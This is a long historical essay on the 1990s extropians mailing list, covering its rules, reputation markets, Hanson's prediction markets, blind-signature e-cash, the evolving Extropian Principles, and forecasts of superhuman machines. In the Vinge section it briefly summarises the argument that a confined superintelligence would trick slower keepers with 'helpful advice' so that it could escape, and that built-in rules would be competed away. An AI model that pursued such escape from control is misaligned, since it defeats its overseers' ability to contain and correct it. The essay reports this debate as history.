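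Moravec was a senior robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and fnerd was a pseudonym. McCluskey took up the argument without mentioning the standing of either. The mailing list made this easier, because messages from professors and strangers arrived in the same plain text and no editor chose between them. From 1996 anybody could join by sending a one-line e-mail to a program. Freeman pointed out that people who feared their employers could subscribe through an anonymous remailer, a service that removes the sender's name. Axios, who administered the list that year, remembers that people earned authority by being clear rather than by holding credentials. He describes his current work as a continuation of the extropian tradition, so he is not a neutral witness, but the 1993 exchange fits his account.

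The early list, however, was less open to strangers. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the institute, wrote in 1998 that most early participants knew each other off the list, and that for a long period it was open only to members of the institute "and other paying subscribers". If non-members could pay for the list alone, that might explain the 500 readers McClellan found besides the members. Freeman once asked why the early messages were private and got a refusal, with a mention of AMIX, a defunct online marketplace for information. He guessed that somebody had once tried to sell the archive there.

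Once the list was open, newcomers had to accept its rules. McFadzean sent them a welcome message asking them to read for a while before writing and to mark their subject lines with labels such as PHIL or SCI. It also included a list of books. Finney warned in the same message that nobody could settle the possibility of immortality in a page or two, so the usual answer to a beginner's question would be "first read the book". The rules banned fighting, insults and replies to insults. Anyone wronged could complain to the administrator, who acted as judge, and appeal to an adjudicator.

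In practice the moderators seldom intervened. In *List Rules Part 1*, one of them described the policy in 2001 as hands-off except in extreme cases, such as when discussion of guns was temporarily banned in 1999. Hughes thought the discussions were often vicious, and reported that some women had left because of the adolescent, "hyper-masculine" style of argument. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list a message about race, for which he apologised in 2023.

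Traffic on the list varied enormously. For most of 1993 the extropians wrote more than the Cypherpunks, according to *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (May 1996). Timothy May, who wrote heavily on both lists, left the extropians in January 1994 and is almost certainly the Tim whom Wilson teased about how quiet the list had become. The statistics that Wilson forwarded, headed 23 May to 3 June 1994, record 24 messages from 21 people, totalling about 61 kilobytes. The digest for 27 July 1993 alone had 58 kilobytes. By January 1996 May had heard that the list carried less than one message a day.

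A year later he heard that there were about 40 messages a day. The list had dropped its subscription fee by then, and May thought the fee had driven people away. He was probably right in part, but several of the busiest writers had also left, and far more people had e-mail by 1997. Traffic stayed at the higher level. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* first covered eight years of messages, which average about 45 a day. It added the successor list in 2026 and now holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years.

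### Trying out private law

*Extropy* had published Bell's "Privately Produced Law" in 1991. The idea, which the economist David Friedman had developed, was that competing private agencies could make and enforce law without a state. Some subscribers tried to govern the mailing list that way, as May (1997) recalled in *Experiments on Mailing Lists*.

Subscribers with a grievance could file suit with a private agency, and anyone could start one. May started an agency with himself as the only member, which the rules did not forbid, and this meant no other agency could judge him. He called private justice "the most absurd" of the experiments. It shared a flaw that critics often find in Friedman's proposal, which is that an agency that depends on its customers has little reason to rule against them. But a mailing list was a poor test, because May could quarrel for free, whereas real agencies would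 have to pay for their fights.

The subscribers also built a stock market in reputations, the Hawthorne Exchange, with a play currency called the thorne. They could buy shares in people, organisations or ideas, and the price was meant to show how highly subscribers thought of each. The July 1993 digest includes a nightly market report. Shares in Drexler, Alcor and May had each last sold for 2 thornes, ten times the price of shares in AI. Shares in RAND, presumably Ayn Rand, were on offer at 0.15 thornes, but nobody had bought any.

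May's price did not mean much, because he had used his thornes to bid up his own shares and had paid another subscriber $15 in real money for more thornes. Finney explained in the same digest that share prices would follow reputations only as long as everyone expected them to, because nothing else tied the two together. Once prices drifted, traders would start following the prices instead, and the link would break. He argued that money was different because a bank that had lent dollars against a house had to accept dollars in repayment and hand over the title, even if everyone else stopped wanting dollars. Without some similar backing, he wrote, the exchange would "surely collapse".

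### Idea futures

Robin Hanson, a physicist by training who worked in AI research, proposed a betting market in *Idea Futures*, an article in issue 8 of *Extropy*. People would trade coupons that paid out if a particular claim proved true. Hanson thought journalists and professors had strong reasons to seem confident but few to be right, and he hoped betting would reward people who were right.

One of Hanson's examples is a coupon that pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. Suppose it trades at 23 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of a landing is 40 per cent expects to gain 17 cents on average by buying it. A trader who thinks the chance is only 10 per cent would prefer the opposite coupon, which pays $1 if nobody lands, because it costs 77 cents and this trader expects it to pay 90 on average. Buying the first coupon raises the Mars price, and buying the second lowers it. When the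 two sides balance at 23 cents, Hanson reads the price as a 23 per cent chance of a landing.

The bank that issues the coupons takes no risk because it sells them in pairs, one of each kind for $1, and exactly one of each pair will pay out. It also buys pairs back for $1, which keeps the prices consistent. If the two coupons cost 23 and 70 cents, a trader could buy both for 93 cents, return them to the bank for $1 and keep 7 cents. Traders would keep doing this until the two prices added up to $1.

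Few people would trade on an obscure claim, so Hanson added a program that always offers a price:

price = 1 / (1 + e^(i/k))

Here *i* is the number of coupons that traders have sold to the program, minus the number they have bought from it, and *k* sets how slowly the price moves. Trading starts at 50 cents. If *k* is 10, ten net purchases raise the price to about 73 cents and ten net sales lower it to about 27 cents. The program's sponsor may lose money, but only up to a limit. Once a coupon sells for 95 cents, the sponsor can lose only another 5 cents on it.

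Reading a price as a probability requires further assumptions. Rich traders move the price more than poor ones, and cautious people may not bet at all. A bet on 2020 would also tie up money for decades, which Hanson dealt with by letting people stake shares or interest-paying bonds. Nobody reached Mars by 2020, so the coupon would have paid nothing, but this would not have proved a price of 23 cents wrong. To test such a market, somebody would have to collect many claims that traded at about 23 cents and see whether about 23 per cent came true.

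Hanson illustrated the scheme with a story about Pat Thgisni ("insight" backwards), a scruffy graduate student with a new theory about neutrinos. Professor Puccuts finds some irrelevant errors in his algebra and shuts the door on him. Pat opens a betting market on his theory, and the odds hover around 15 per cent until a senator asks why nobody is testing it. The university quietly bets against Pat to make the senator go away, and the odds fall to 2 per cent. But the university's money attracts speculators, who hire students to redo the calculations. Pat turns out to be right and makes $700,000 on a stake of $20,000. He never gets an academic job, and Puccuts keeps his tenure, having never bet any money of his own.

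In Hanson's story, a rich institution can distort the price for a while, as May had with $15. Unlike shares in May, though, the claim about neutrinos is eventually settled by a judge, so people who push its price away from the truth lose money to anyone who notices. Hanson's defence depends on there being enough informed traders to notice, and he had no real market to show that there would be.

He listed dozens of other objections and said that longer papers answered many of them. One concerned the claim that nuclear war would destroy 90 per cent of the world by 2020. People who bet on a catastrophe may not live to collect, or the bank may no longer exist to pay them, so they have little reason to buy the coupon even if they think the catastrophe is likely. The price would then be too low. The problem is worst for human extinction, where no winner could collect.

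Gambling laws were a more immediate obstacle, since they banned strangers throughout the United States from betting publicly on science. Britain allowed such bets, but a bookmaker there told Hanson that the firms preferred subjects such as UFOs and yetis, which got their odds into the newspapers. He therefore tried a board game, which he failed to sell, and then a play-money game by e-mail, which he never finished. He had tired of the effort by about 1992.

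Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a catalogue text for an Austrian arts prize, describes what happened next. In 1994 McFadzean showed Hanson's article to some friends who met weekly in a bar at the University of Calgary. Two of them, Sean Morgan and Mark James, built a play-money version for the web and announced it to the extropians' list on 23 September. It had about 30 players within a month and more than 600 by April 1995. Such schemes are now usually called prediction markets. On his later web page about them, Hanson still complains of "big-shot academics".

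Hanson had noticed that people became more careful about their claims when challenged to bet on them, and he wanted to make such challenges routine. He suggested that schools might admit students according to the market odds of their getting good grades, and that officials might consult a market on whether a death was suspicious enough for an autopsy. But distrust of credentials did not get him a hearing outside the movement. In 1993, with no qualifications in the subject and no contacts, he went back to graduate school at Caltech to become a credentialed expert in the design of institutions.

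### Electronic cash

Finney began his 1993 article, *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, with the problem that paying by card or cheque leaves a record, and computers were making such records easy to combine. He opposed a law against misusing the data because he thought governments would exempt themselves and the law would restrict what individuals could do. He preferred the work of the Dutch-based cryptographer David Chaum, who wanted to make payments that left no such record.

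Finney described three layers of protection. The first is public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a secret key that unlocks it. The owner can also sign messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The second layer hides who is writing to whom. The sender puts a locked message inside another message addressed to a forwarding computer, which removes the sender's name before passing it on. A cautious sender uses a chain of these computers and stays hidden as long as one of their operators is honest. People can build a reputation without giving their names by signing all their anonymous messages with the same key.

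The third layer is the money, which consists of numbers that a bank has signed. Anyone can copy a number, so each note has a serial number, and the bank refuses any it has seen before. But if the bank knew which serial numbers it had issued to Alice, it could track her spending. Chaum found a way for the bank to sign a serial number without seeing it. Finney told his readers that the method was too complex to describe, but in December of that year he explained the version by Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor to the Cypherpunks.

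Small numbers are enough to show the principle. Suppose the bank signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and keeping only the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and again keeping only the remainder after division by 33.

1. Alice chooses the serial number 5 and a secret random number, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the bank.
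2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the 7. The remainder of 7⁷ is 28, which it sends back.
3. Alice divides 28 by her secret number and gets 14.
4. She pays a shop with the pair 5 and 14. The shop checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, and the bank checks that nobody has spent number 5 before.

The bank has seen 7 and 28, so it cannot tell that the note numbered 5 was Alice's. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long, and an extra step stops people from making up valid pairs.

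Finney expected banking law to slow this down, and passed on a prediction that electronic money might first succeed on a black market. Chaum had already founded a company, DigiCash, in Amsterdam. According to *Digital Cash*, Szabo went there to work for him. Issue 15 of *Extropy* then carried three articles on digital and private money, including one by the economist Lawrence White.

By this time many of the same people were writing on the Cypherpunks list, which had started in October 1992. Finney, Szabo, May, Perry Metzger and Wei Dai wrote on both lists. May and Metzger left the extropians at about the same time, and Dai later put an archive of the extropians' list online. The Cypherpunks concentrated on cryptography and cared less about living forever. In January 1996 May guessed that only a dozen or so readers of the Cypherpunks list still subscribed to the extropians' list, which was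 then nearly silent.

Chaum's system needed a bank to catch people who spent the same note twice, and a government could close the bank. In 1998 Dai proposed b-money, which would have needed no bank, and the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto cited it ten years later in the paper that introduced Bitcoin. *A double feature on the extropians* calls Finney, Dai and Szabo "all three of the likely candidates" for Nakamoto. No one has shown who invented Bitcoin. The three had the right interests and skills, but so did other Cypherpunks.

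Finney was one of Bitcoin's first users, and Nakamoto sent him coins in January 2009. No bank had to accept the coins in exchange for a house, so by the argument Finney had made against the thorne in 1993, they should have become worthless.

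## The Extropian Principles and how they changed, 1990 to 2003

An extropian was someone who accepted the Extropian Principles, which Max More spent thirteen years rewriting. The first version came out in 1990, the same year as his essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". More later summarised the essay as arguing that transhumanism could serve some of the functions of a religion without faith or a higher power. He was never quite sure what to make of religious believers who agreed with him. In 1997 he described one subscriber, David Ross, who accepted the divinity of Jesus as well as uploading and physical immortality, as "thoroughly odd and mysterious" in his beliefs.

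Part of version 2.01, from August 1992, survives in a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. In it, More sought "personal power" and "infinite existence". By version 2.6, in January 1996, he sought the slightly more modest "effectiveness" and "advancing without end". Extropians remembered the five principles by the initials BEST DO IT SO, for Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy* records these initials beside version 2.5.

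### The five principles of 1996

Under Boundless Expansion, More called for greater intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the settlement of space. He supported this with a short history of life, in which mindless matter gave rise to creatures that reacted chemically, then to animals with instincts, then to animals that learned from reward and punishment, and finally to people, who sped up the process with science. More wanted people to continue it. But past growth in intelligence does not show that it ought to grow further, and More partly conceded this in August 1996, while looking for a new name for the principle. A subscriber, Eric Watt Forste, objected to "boundless evolution" because biologists treat evolution as value-neutral, and More agreed. The case for expansion therefore rests on the value of longer and more capable lives. In practice, following the principle means supporting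 economic growth and no longer treating ageing as inevitable.

Self-Transformation is the principle of improving oneself. More argued that people can respect themselves as they are and still imagine a better self. He recommended research on ageing, cryonics, drugs that might sharpen the mind, meditation and fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. He thought people should judge the risks of such experiments for themselves and not blame anyone else for the results. In his view, compulsion weakens the link between people's choices and the consequences, so they never learn to choose well. This argument is strongest when the person experimenting bears the whole risk. The individualism owes something to Ayn Rand, whose *Atlas Shrugged* was among the ten books More thought newcomers should read first.

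More distinguished Dynamic Optimism from faith, by which he meant relying on God, the state or extraterrestrials to put things right. He argued that faith makes people passive, while confidence in their own efforts makes them act. He thought an optimist should look for opportunities, learn from mistakes, refuse to "whine" and encourage others to do the same. In *PHIL/PSYCH*, More (1997) announced a rewritten essay on the subject that identified twelve characteristics of dynamic optimists. He also defended optimism on factual grounds, arguing that living standards were rising, science was accelerating and more researchers were at work than ever before.

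Under the principle of Intelligent Technology, More described technology as an extension of human intellect and will, and expected people to evolve alongside their machines and eventually merge with them. He drew on Eric Drexler's work on molecular machines and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, which is about robots that inherit the Earth. More asked people to welcome new technology and support its development, but he assumed that they would keep up with the machines. McCluskey had worried on the list in 1993 that an AI might arrive before he could upload. Merging would not help him in that case.

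Spontaneous Order has the most developed argument. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) gives markets, living things, languages and crystals as examples of order that nobody designed. In each case the parts follow rules, and a pattern forms that the rules don't specify. In the Game of Life, for example, a computer switches each square of a grid on or off according to the state of its neighbours, and this produces shapes that glide across the screen.

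More based his case for markets on the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. Planners would have to know what billions of people want and can do, but some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. A good shopkeeper, for example, may be unable to explain how she handles her customers. Official statistics also arrive late and are repeatedly corrected. In a market, each buyer and seller acts on what they know, and everyone else can respond to the resulting price without learning the reasons behind it. Property rights make this possible. More concluded that governments should leave people alone to experiment on themselves, and suggested starting by abolishing the US Food and Drug Administration.

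More also compared people who think that life needs a creator with people who think that an economy needs a planner. He thought both underestimate what can arise without design, which might explain why so many extropians were atheists and free-marketeers. His ten books included Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* for biology and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* for economics. Subscribers had tried out Friedman's scheme for private law on the list. But evolution also produced ageing and death, which extropians wanted to abolish, so an order is not good merely because nobody designed it. More did not claim that it was, and he pointed out that nobody should wait for an essay to organise itself. The case for markets therefore depends on Hayek's argument about knowledge, and the comparison with biology adds little to it.

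### Bostrom's description, 1997

In October 1997 a subscriber who was helping to set up a transhumanist group in the Netherlands asked for the difference between extropianism and transhumanism in one word, or two at most. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied that extropianism includes the doctrine that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing". Anarcho-capitalists want private firms to supply everything, including police and courts. Max More objected that the principles had never included even libertarianism, and that they expressed attitudes and values but left open how to organise a society. The next day Bostrom called his description confused and apologised. But he still asked whether an extropian had to believe in something broadly like libertarianism, because he had seen subscribers scold Erik Moeller for questioning the "basics".

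Two days later More described a hypothetical extropian who was not a libertarian. She admires markets and opposes nearly all regulation, but she supports taxes to fund education vouchers. After studying the evidence, she also wants governments to act together on global warming and the ozone layer. More said a strict libertarian could not accept any tax. Moeller was a different case because he opposed spontaneous order and self-ownership, which were basic principles.

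Parts of version 2.6 support More. The word "libertarian" appears only in the title of a recommended book, and he writes that planned orders have their place. In the 1991 essay he had also declined to say whether a free market needs a state. Other passages are much harder to reconcile with his reply. More rejects coercion even for the "good of the whole", and a libertarian would describe a tax for vouchers as coercion of that kind. He calls the free market the embodiment of spontaneous order and lists democracy, with tribalism and feudalism, among the things people are "evolving away from". Self-ownership, one of his two basics, was not yet a principle.

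Bostrom was wrong to treat anarcho-capitalism as a requirement, but he conceded more than he needed to. Anyone who accepted version 2.6 as written also accepted strongly free-market politics. Less than a year later, More wrote that an explicit statement in favour of markets "clearly differentiates Extropianism from other brands of transhumanism".

### From five principles to seven

By then, More had been thinking about dropping Spontaneous Order for at least three years. In August 1996 he told the list that people without a background in the theory did not understand the principle, and that it might suggest that extropians liked every spontaneous order. He chose Self-Ownership as a replacement, which he said would cover free markets, personal responsibility, self-esteem and respect for others.

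In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked in September for comments on a new draft, which still included Spontaneous Order and made the support for markets more explicit. Dan Fabulich, a subscriber who liked capitalism, thought that someone who preferred a moneyless system should be able to remain an extropian. More answered that markets did not need money, and that if central allocation ever proved better, he would revise the principles then.

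More revised the principles within six weeks. Another subscriber, J. Maxwell Legg, had proposed a moneyless economy, and More decided that the principles should be compatible with it so long as people remained free to experiment. He still thought markets were usually the best arrangement, but he no longer wanted the principles to require that belief. He did want to rule out a "Stalinist transhumanism". By 21 October he had replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society.

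The new name, Open Society, recalls the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Open Society and Its Enemies* joined the reading list. Popper held that everyone makes mistakes, so a society needs institutions that let people criticise and correct those mistakes. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) applied this idea by replacing Spontaneous Order's preference for one institution with a commitment to keep all institutions, including markets, open to improvement.

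One member, Dick Gray, reacted with "surprise and chagrin" because he had always thought extropians were libertarian transhumanists. More (1998) replied that he would feel silly expelling someone for thinking that only government could deal with some real problem. He had made much the same argument against Bostrom, but now the principles supported it. Not everyone noticed a difference. In 2002 Chris Hibbert told More that he could sort nearly all the principles, though not Dynamic Optimism, into transhumanism or libertarianism.

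Boundless Expansion became Perpetual Progress for another reason. More explained in 2000 that the old name had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, with a "pave over the universe" image, and that the new one stressed improvement. His later talk *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* gave the same explanation. The search for a name had begun in 1996, when Forste complained that people kept inventing a principle of "boundless optimism". Tom Bell suggested "limitless improvement", with the mnemonic SO LIBIDO. More liked "limitless" but was wary of the mnemonic, which he said drew attention to something "hardly central to the principles".

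Dynamic Optimism became Practical Optimism because "dynamic" sounded naive. The word reminded Curt Adams of salespeople he had worked with, who were always racing towards the next great solution and never checked whether the last one had worked. Max More hoped that "practical" would suggest optimism that was active and critical.

More (2003) went further in *Principles of Extropy*. He dropped "Extropian" from the title and explained that "we" meant any reader who agreed, not a group.

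| | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| The self | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Attitude | Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Means | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Society | Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society |
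| Additions | | Self-Direction, Rational Thinking | Self-Direction, Rational Thinking |
| Leaving Earth | "The future will bring" it | "We expect" it | It is "likely" |
| Resources | Limits "are not immutable" | "No shortage" | "We can continue to find" them |

The wording became more careful as well. In 1996 More wrote that reaching one's goals "requires only" self-belief, hard work and a willingness to change strategy. In 1998 he deleted "only", which made these necessary for success but no longer enough to guarantee it. He also dropped the singularity from the principles that year. In 2003 he left artificial intelligence out of his list of technologies that would speed up the transformation, though he kept "intelligent agents".

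Some members missed the old style. Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, wrote that she had spent years chanting principles 1, 3 and 5, the three that More had renamed, and now felt like a fool because they hardly existed any more.

### Growth, energy and Julian Simon

Max More kept the idea of endless growth in all three versions, but the supply of energy is a serious obstacle to it. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. If use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would double every 35 years and reach the sun's entire output in about 1,550 years. Some 1,300 years later it would equal the output of a hundred billion suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, before any spaceship could have crossed the galaxy. Growth at a steady percentage therefore has to stop, and settling space would not delay that for very long.

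Extropians reply that progress need not mean using more energy. When a subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, asked in 1996 whether "energy" and "growth" in the definition of extropy referred to the economy, More said he mostly meant personal energy and personal growth. But he admitted that extropians would probably need more of the economic kind too: "Try going to the stars on a small energy budget."

Thinking takes energy, but the physicist Freeman Dyson, whom More quotes near the start of the principles, proposed a way for minds to think forever on a finite supply. An expanding universe cools, and the colder a computer's surroundings are, the less energy each step of a calculation needs. If minds slowed down as the universe cooled, each thought could use less energy than the one before. If each used half as much as the last, an endless series of thoughts would need only twice the energy of the first.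 In 1998, however, astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In that kind of universe the temperature never falls below a certain level, so each thought needs at least a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

"Without end" is therefore probably false if taken literally, although the death of the universe is too distant to be a reason to slow down this century. Max More also made the weaker claim that people should question every limit before accepting it, and this objection does not refute that claim.

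Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* concerns much closer limits. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises. People then use less of it, miners look for more, and inventors have a reason to find substitutes, such as the glass fibres that replaced copper in many telephone cables. Simon thought people usually end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, after adjusting for inflation. He won, though he would have lost in some other decades.

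More concluded in version 2.6 that prices prevent "any need for a brake on growth". This goes too far, because prices encourage conservation only when somebody has to pay. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so polluting it does not become more expensive as its condition gets worse. More's usual answer was to extend private property to the air, but his imaginary extropian of 1997 had conceded that this would not work for global warming. Substitution also has a limit. Aluminium can replace copper, but nothing can replace usable energy, because making any substitute uses energy.

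More's other reply was that people who expected to live for centuries would take better care of the planet. In 1996 he wrote that long lives "will" foster foresight, but in 1998 he wrote only that they "may". Simon's argument is good evidence against predictions that a particular metal will soon run out, but it does not show that growth can continue forever.

### What extropy measures

Burkhead also questioned the definition of extropy as "a measure" of eight things, asking, "Measure? in what units?" More conceded that "measure" might be the wrong word, since people could measure at most some of the eight. Morrow recalled that when Bell coined "extropy", he avoided "negentropy" because it already had a narrow technical meaning.

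Extropy covers several goods that can conflict. If one society has more intelligence and another has more diversity, nobody can say which has more extropy without first deciding how much each good is worth, and More gave no weights. Burkhead asked whether extropians should oppose the blending of cultures. More said he would be disturbed if all cultures but one disappeared, unless rational criticism had caused it, which he found hard to believe. He evidently valued diversity partly because it gives people more ideas to compare, but the definition of extropy does not include this reason.

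More removed "experience" from the list because he had meant only "extropic" experience, and that made the definition partly circular. The later phrase "capacity for improvement" has the same problem, since people need to know what counts as better before they can recognise an improvement.

More replied that he had never intended a complete philosophy, or a hierarchy derived from one supreme value. In 2000 he called the principles "more like attractors than axioms". This is a reasonable defence of a list of ideals, since many people live by several values that they cannot combine into a single measure. But without a hierarchy, "increase extropy" gives no guidance in the hard cases, such as when a new technology would make people more capable and less safe.

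### Optimism and danger

In November 1996 a subscriber called David asked More whether a person could be too optimistic. The answer depends on what the person is optimistic about. If success depends mostly on effort, someone who expects to succeed may try harder and so be more likely to succeed. But optimism has no effect on whether a dangerous replicator escapes from a laboratory.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that uses 1 unit would prevent it. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 2 units, so the precaution is worth taking. An optimist who puts the chance at half a per cent expects to lose only half a unit and skips the precaution. This optimism could lead to the loss of everything, whereas overrating one's own talents may waste a few years.

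Such a bias might also spread through a group. Max More wanted extropians to "radiate" optimism and strengthen it in one another, so a member with bad news might have hesitated to share it. He replied that a rational optimist acknowledges problems without letting them dominate, and in 1998 he added Rational Thinking as a principle and wrote that practical optimism "means critical optimism". In 2013, More agreed that early transhumanist discussions had emphasised the positive, but said they had never ignored risk entirely. He also thought that dwelling on catastrophes could make them seem inevitable or even desirable. Pessimism can distort judgement too, which is a reason to estimate dangers separately from choosing an attitude towards them.

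In version 2.6, More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and issuing "irresponsible doomsday predictions", but he also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". These positions are consistent if he was attacking only environmentalists, but he did not explain how to tell an irresponsible prediction from a sound warning. One of the ten books he listed, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, contained a doomsday warning about replicators. More did not say who should be careful, or what to do if careful developers fell behind careless ones, and he immediately went on to recommend "surging ahead". In 1998 he removed the attack on doomsday predictions and advised steering between complacency and recklessness. He kept the words about careful development in 2003, a year before his proactionary principle offered a rule for weighing the risks of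 new technology.

More's politics made the problem harder. It is reasonable to let people take their own risks with an unapproved drug, but a replicator puts everyone at risk. The market order he described in 1991 relies mainly on restitution to remedy harm, and nobody would be left to pay or receive it after an extinction.

Bostrom had raised this problem in 1997, in the same message as his apology. He asked whether an extropian could believe that a worldwide dictatorship was probably the only way to stop a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth. More compared the question to asking a peaceable person whether they would kill someone in a lifeboat, and asked what probability Bostrom meant by "probably". He supposed that an extropian could support the dictatorship while looking for something better, if survival came first and the dictatorship would not end extropian goals for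 ever. But he doubted that any extropians thought a dictatorship would work, and his answer was no under "anything remotely like normal assumptions".

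## Forecasts of superhuman machines, 1988 to 1998

Max More removed the singularity from his principles in 1998, the same year that extropians examined the idea most closely. By then they had ten years of forecasts that gave dates to argue about, and most of those dates were based on the falling price of computers.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec set out the method in *Mind Children* (1988). He had spent years writing programs that let robots see, so he knew roughly how much computing it takes to detect an edge or a movement in a picture, which is much the same job the retina does. He estimated how fast a computer would have to run to replace a retina, scaled the figure up to a whole brain, and projected the price of computing forward to estimate when such a machine would be affordable. He calculated that matching the brain would take ten trillion calculations a second, and expected a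 supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030.

Ten years later he raised the estimate tenfold. The sum in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) has three steps.

1. The retina sends its output down a million nerve fibres, each reporting edges and movements in one patch of the image. It handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
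2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s. By his figures, personal computers had gone from 10 MIPS in 1993 to a little over 100 in 1997. They needed to become another million times faster, which is about twenty doublings. That would take 24 years, until 2021, at the pace of those four years, or 30 years, until 2027, with a doubling every 18 months. Nick Bostrom announced the paper to the list in March 1998.

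The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec's only check on it was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. The two numbers agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which is plausible, but a tenth or a three-hundredth is plausible too.

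Moravec knew that fast hardware alone would not produce a thinking machine. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he judged that conventional AI had imitated some aspects of rational thought but had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem. He expected the fastest progress to come from robotics, where machines would retrace the evolution of animals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He thought reptile-like machines possible within the decade, and machines that learn like mammals during the next half century. A 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, gives 2040 as his date for robots as smart as people, more than ten years after he expected cheap hardware. His "Pigs in Cyberspace" is about what such minds might do with the rest of the universe.

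### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, had been writing about the singularity since 1983. He gave the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

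Vernor Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build an intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" along with its users, people might become closely joined to their computers, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from scratch. Someone with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

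Like I. J. Good, Vinge expected clever machines to design cleverer ones, and he added a reason to think they would do it quickly. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution on living bodies. People can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran these mental simulations faster still would outpace people as people had outpaced animals. This comparison makes a large speed-up believable but gives no way to calculate how large or sudden it would be.

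Vinge disagreed with Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year of the prisoner's thinking would last about half a minute for the masters, and over several such years the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that also made escape possible. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because strict rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the version without them. He thought the same competition would defeat any legal ban.

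The dates depended on computer hardware, and Vinge admitted that experts disagreed enormously about how far it was from matching the brain. At a workshop in 1992, a few participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and most thought computers would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because the design work would become too complex to automate. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that the first thinking machine would run on hardware much more powerful than a brain. He thought the machine might surprise even its builders, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters."

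Hardware kept improving. Individual processors stopped getting much faster in about 2005, but manufacturers put more of them side by side. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) still listed the singularity as one of several scenarios. In another, software never catches up with hardware and programmers become archaeologists of old code.

### Bostrom's two estimates

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that superintelligence might arrive by about 2033. Five people from extropian circles, including Hal Finney and Robin Hanson, commented on drafts. Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower estimate for the brain. He calculated the upper estimate by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and rounded it to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at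 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second.

| Estimate for the brain | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2004 | 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16 | 2015 | 2024 | The US government's Summit passed it in 2018 |

The dates are Bostrom's, and allow up to two years more than the bare sum. Both held up.

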